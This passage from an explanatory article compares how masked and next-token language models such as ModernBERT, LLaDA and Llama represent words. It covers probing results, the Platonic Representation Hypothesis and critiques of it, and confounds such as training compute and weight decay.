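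Llama scored highest on all four directed relations. It also scored highest when the nouns were swapped and the probe had to predict the reverse relation, though its best score on that test was only 0.18. In another test, the probes were trained only on direct links, such as "robin" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", and tested on indirect ones, such as "robin" to "animal". Llama averaged 0.13 and ModernBERT 0.09, while LLaDA fell slightly below the random control. All the models did worse on longer chains.

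These rankings don't follow model size or training objective. LLaDA has about 20 times as many parameters as ModernBERT, and both learn by filling in masks, yet ModernBERT scores at least as high on every relation. Averaged over all seven categories, LLaDA scores about the same as fastText. The choice of layer may partly explain LLaDA's result, because Cao and colleagues' main results use final-layer vectors for visible words, while LLaDA's training loss is computed only on masked words.

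### The word or its context?

Cao and colleagues also tested how much the probes rely on the word itself and on its context. To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask symbol in ModernBERT and LLaDA. In Llama, they used the vector of the preceding token, which has no access to the word. To remove the context, they made each position attend either only to itself or equally to every available position. They trained new probes each time and averaged the drop in F1.

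| What they removed | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word (hypernymy) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Context (hypernymy) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Word (holonymy) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Context (holonymy) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Context matters more than the word itself in both masked models, while the opposite is true in Llama. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite result, but the tables, abstract and conclusion all match the one given here.) On indirect links, the word usually matters more in all three models.

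This is the study's best evidence that the objective has an effect, because ModernBERT and LLaDA resemble each other despite differing in size. Cao and colleagues suggest that next-token models encode more varied information about a word because they learn both how it follows from the earlier text and what may come after it.

The contrast could also come from how the word was removed. A bidirectional model can predict a masked word from the text on both sides, but Llama's vector for the preceding token depends only on the text to the left of the word. Hiding a word therefore removes less information from the masked models, even if all three models represent visible words in the same way.

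### The hypothesis that representations converge

If the objective has only a limited effect, large models trained in different ways might end up with similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

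They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The argument about size applies across objectives only if those objectives have similar best solutions.

Masked diffusion and next-token prediction partly meet that condition. By masking everything to the right of a given point, a perfect masked diffusion model could reproduce every prediction of a perfect next-token model. But equal predictions don't require equal vectors, especially when the two models predict different tokens from the same position. The mathematical argument that Huh and colleagues offer concerns a third kind of training, in which a model learns to recognise which observations occurred close together. The ideal vectors then satisfy

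f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together and c is a constant. This result doesn't directly cover either BERT's objective or GPT-2's.

To measure convergence, they give two models the same items, find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, and compute the share that the models have in common:

sᵢ = |Nₖ(i in model A) ∩ Nₖ(i in model B)| / k

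With k = 10, an item with three shared neighbours scores 0.3. The measure doesn't require the models' vectors to have the same length, and it works for images and text if each image has a caption.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and data, and found that the more capable ones were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

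### Replies to the hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Larger models' extra dimensions inflate many scores, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so larger models have more chances of a high score. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall arrangement, but models still agreed significantly on which items are neighbours.

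In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 captioned images, one photograph of a car may be another's nearest neighbour simply because there are few cars. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million while keeping k at 10, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same type of input still scored 0.35 to 0.62. When the researchers measured language ability by reasoning tests, its link to agreement with vision also levelled off in recent models.

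Two later papers give the hypothesis some support. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though text and vision models still agree much less than two models of the same type. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves convergence for one kind of training under idealised conditions. Its 109-million-parameter text encoder agreed with vision models better than next-token models 660 times larger did. This suggests that convergence can depend heavily on the training objective, and that increasing a model's size is an inefficient way to make up for an unsuitable objective.

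### Do masked and next-token models converge?

The comparisons of large masked and next-token models don't test this directly. Goel and colleagues compare vectors only within each model, and two models could arrange words in the same way while dividing the computation differently among their layers. Cao and colleagues compare probe scores, which can match even when the vectors are arranged differently.

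The limited indirect evidence gives the hypothesis little support. The three language models rank the noun relations in broadly similar order, but this agreement is weak evidence because they learned from text in which those relations leave similar traces. Llama's scores are closer to those of the much smaller ModernBERT than to those of LLaDA, which is the same size as Llama. If size drove convergence across objectives, we might expect the opposite. But with only one model of each kind, differences in training could easily explain this result.

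Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families arranged captions within the same image category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the language models they name, such as OpenLLaMA and Gemma 2, learn by next-token prediction, so their agreement doesn't show that models trained on different objectives converge. Number embeddings also call for caution, since models can share the same spikes while only some of them separate numbers by last digit.

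### What remains unmatched

Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over six times as many as LLaDA. For models of equal size, that takes over six times the computation. Even with equal computation, the models might not be equally well trained, because earlier work cited by Nie and colleagues suggests that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood. LLaDA also has its own tokenizer, narrower feed-forward layers and separate key weights for every attention head, whereas Llama shares key weights among heads. As with BERT and GPT-2, the models differ in both the loss and the direction of attention.

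Settings that seem unrelated to the training objective can change how two objectives compare. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 257-million-parameter models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights, masked diffusion reached a loss of 3.60 and next-token prediction 3.88. Stronger weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 for masked diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction. This is roughly a tie, since the diffusion figure is an upper bound. Most of the apparent advantage of masking therefore came from too little weight decay in the next-token model.

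In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained a small model of each type on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The diffusion model had 32% more parameters, and the study compared losses and generated text, not vectors. Alongside LLaDA-8B, Nie and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model and a next-token model with 1 billion parameters each, using the same architecture and data, but reported only benchmark scores. Applying the nearest-neighbour measure, with Gröger and colleagues' correction, to that pair would test convergence across objectives far more directly than comparing LLaDA with Llama.
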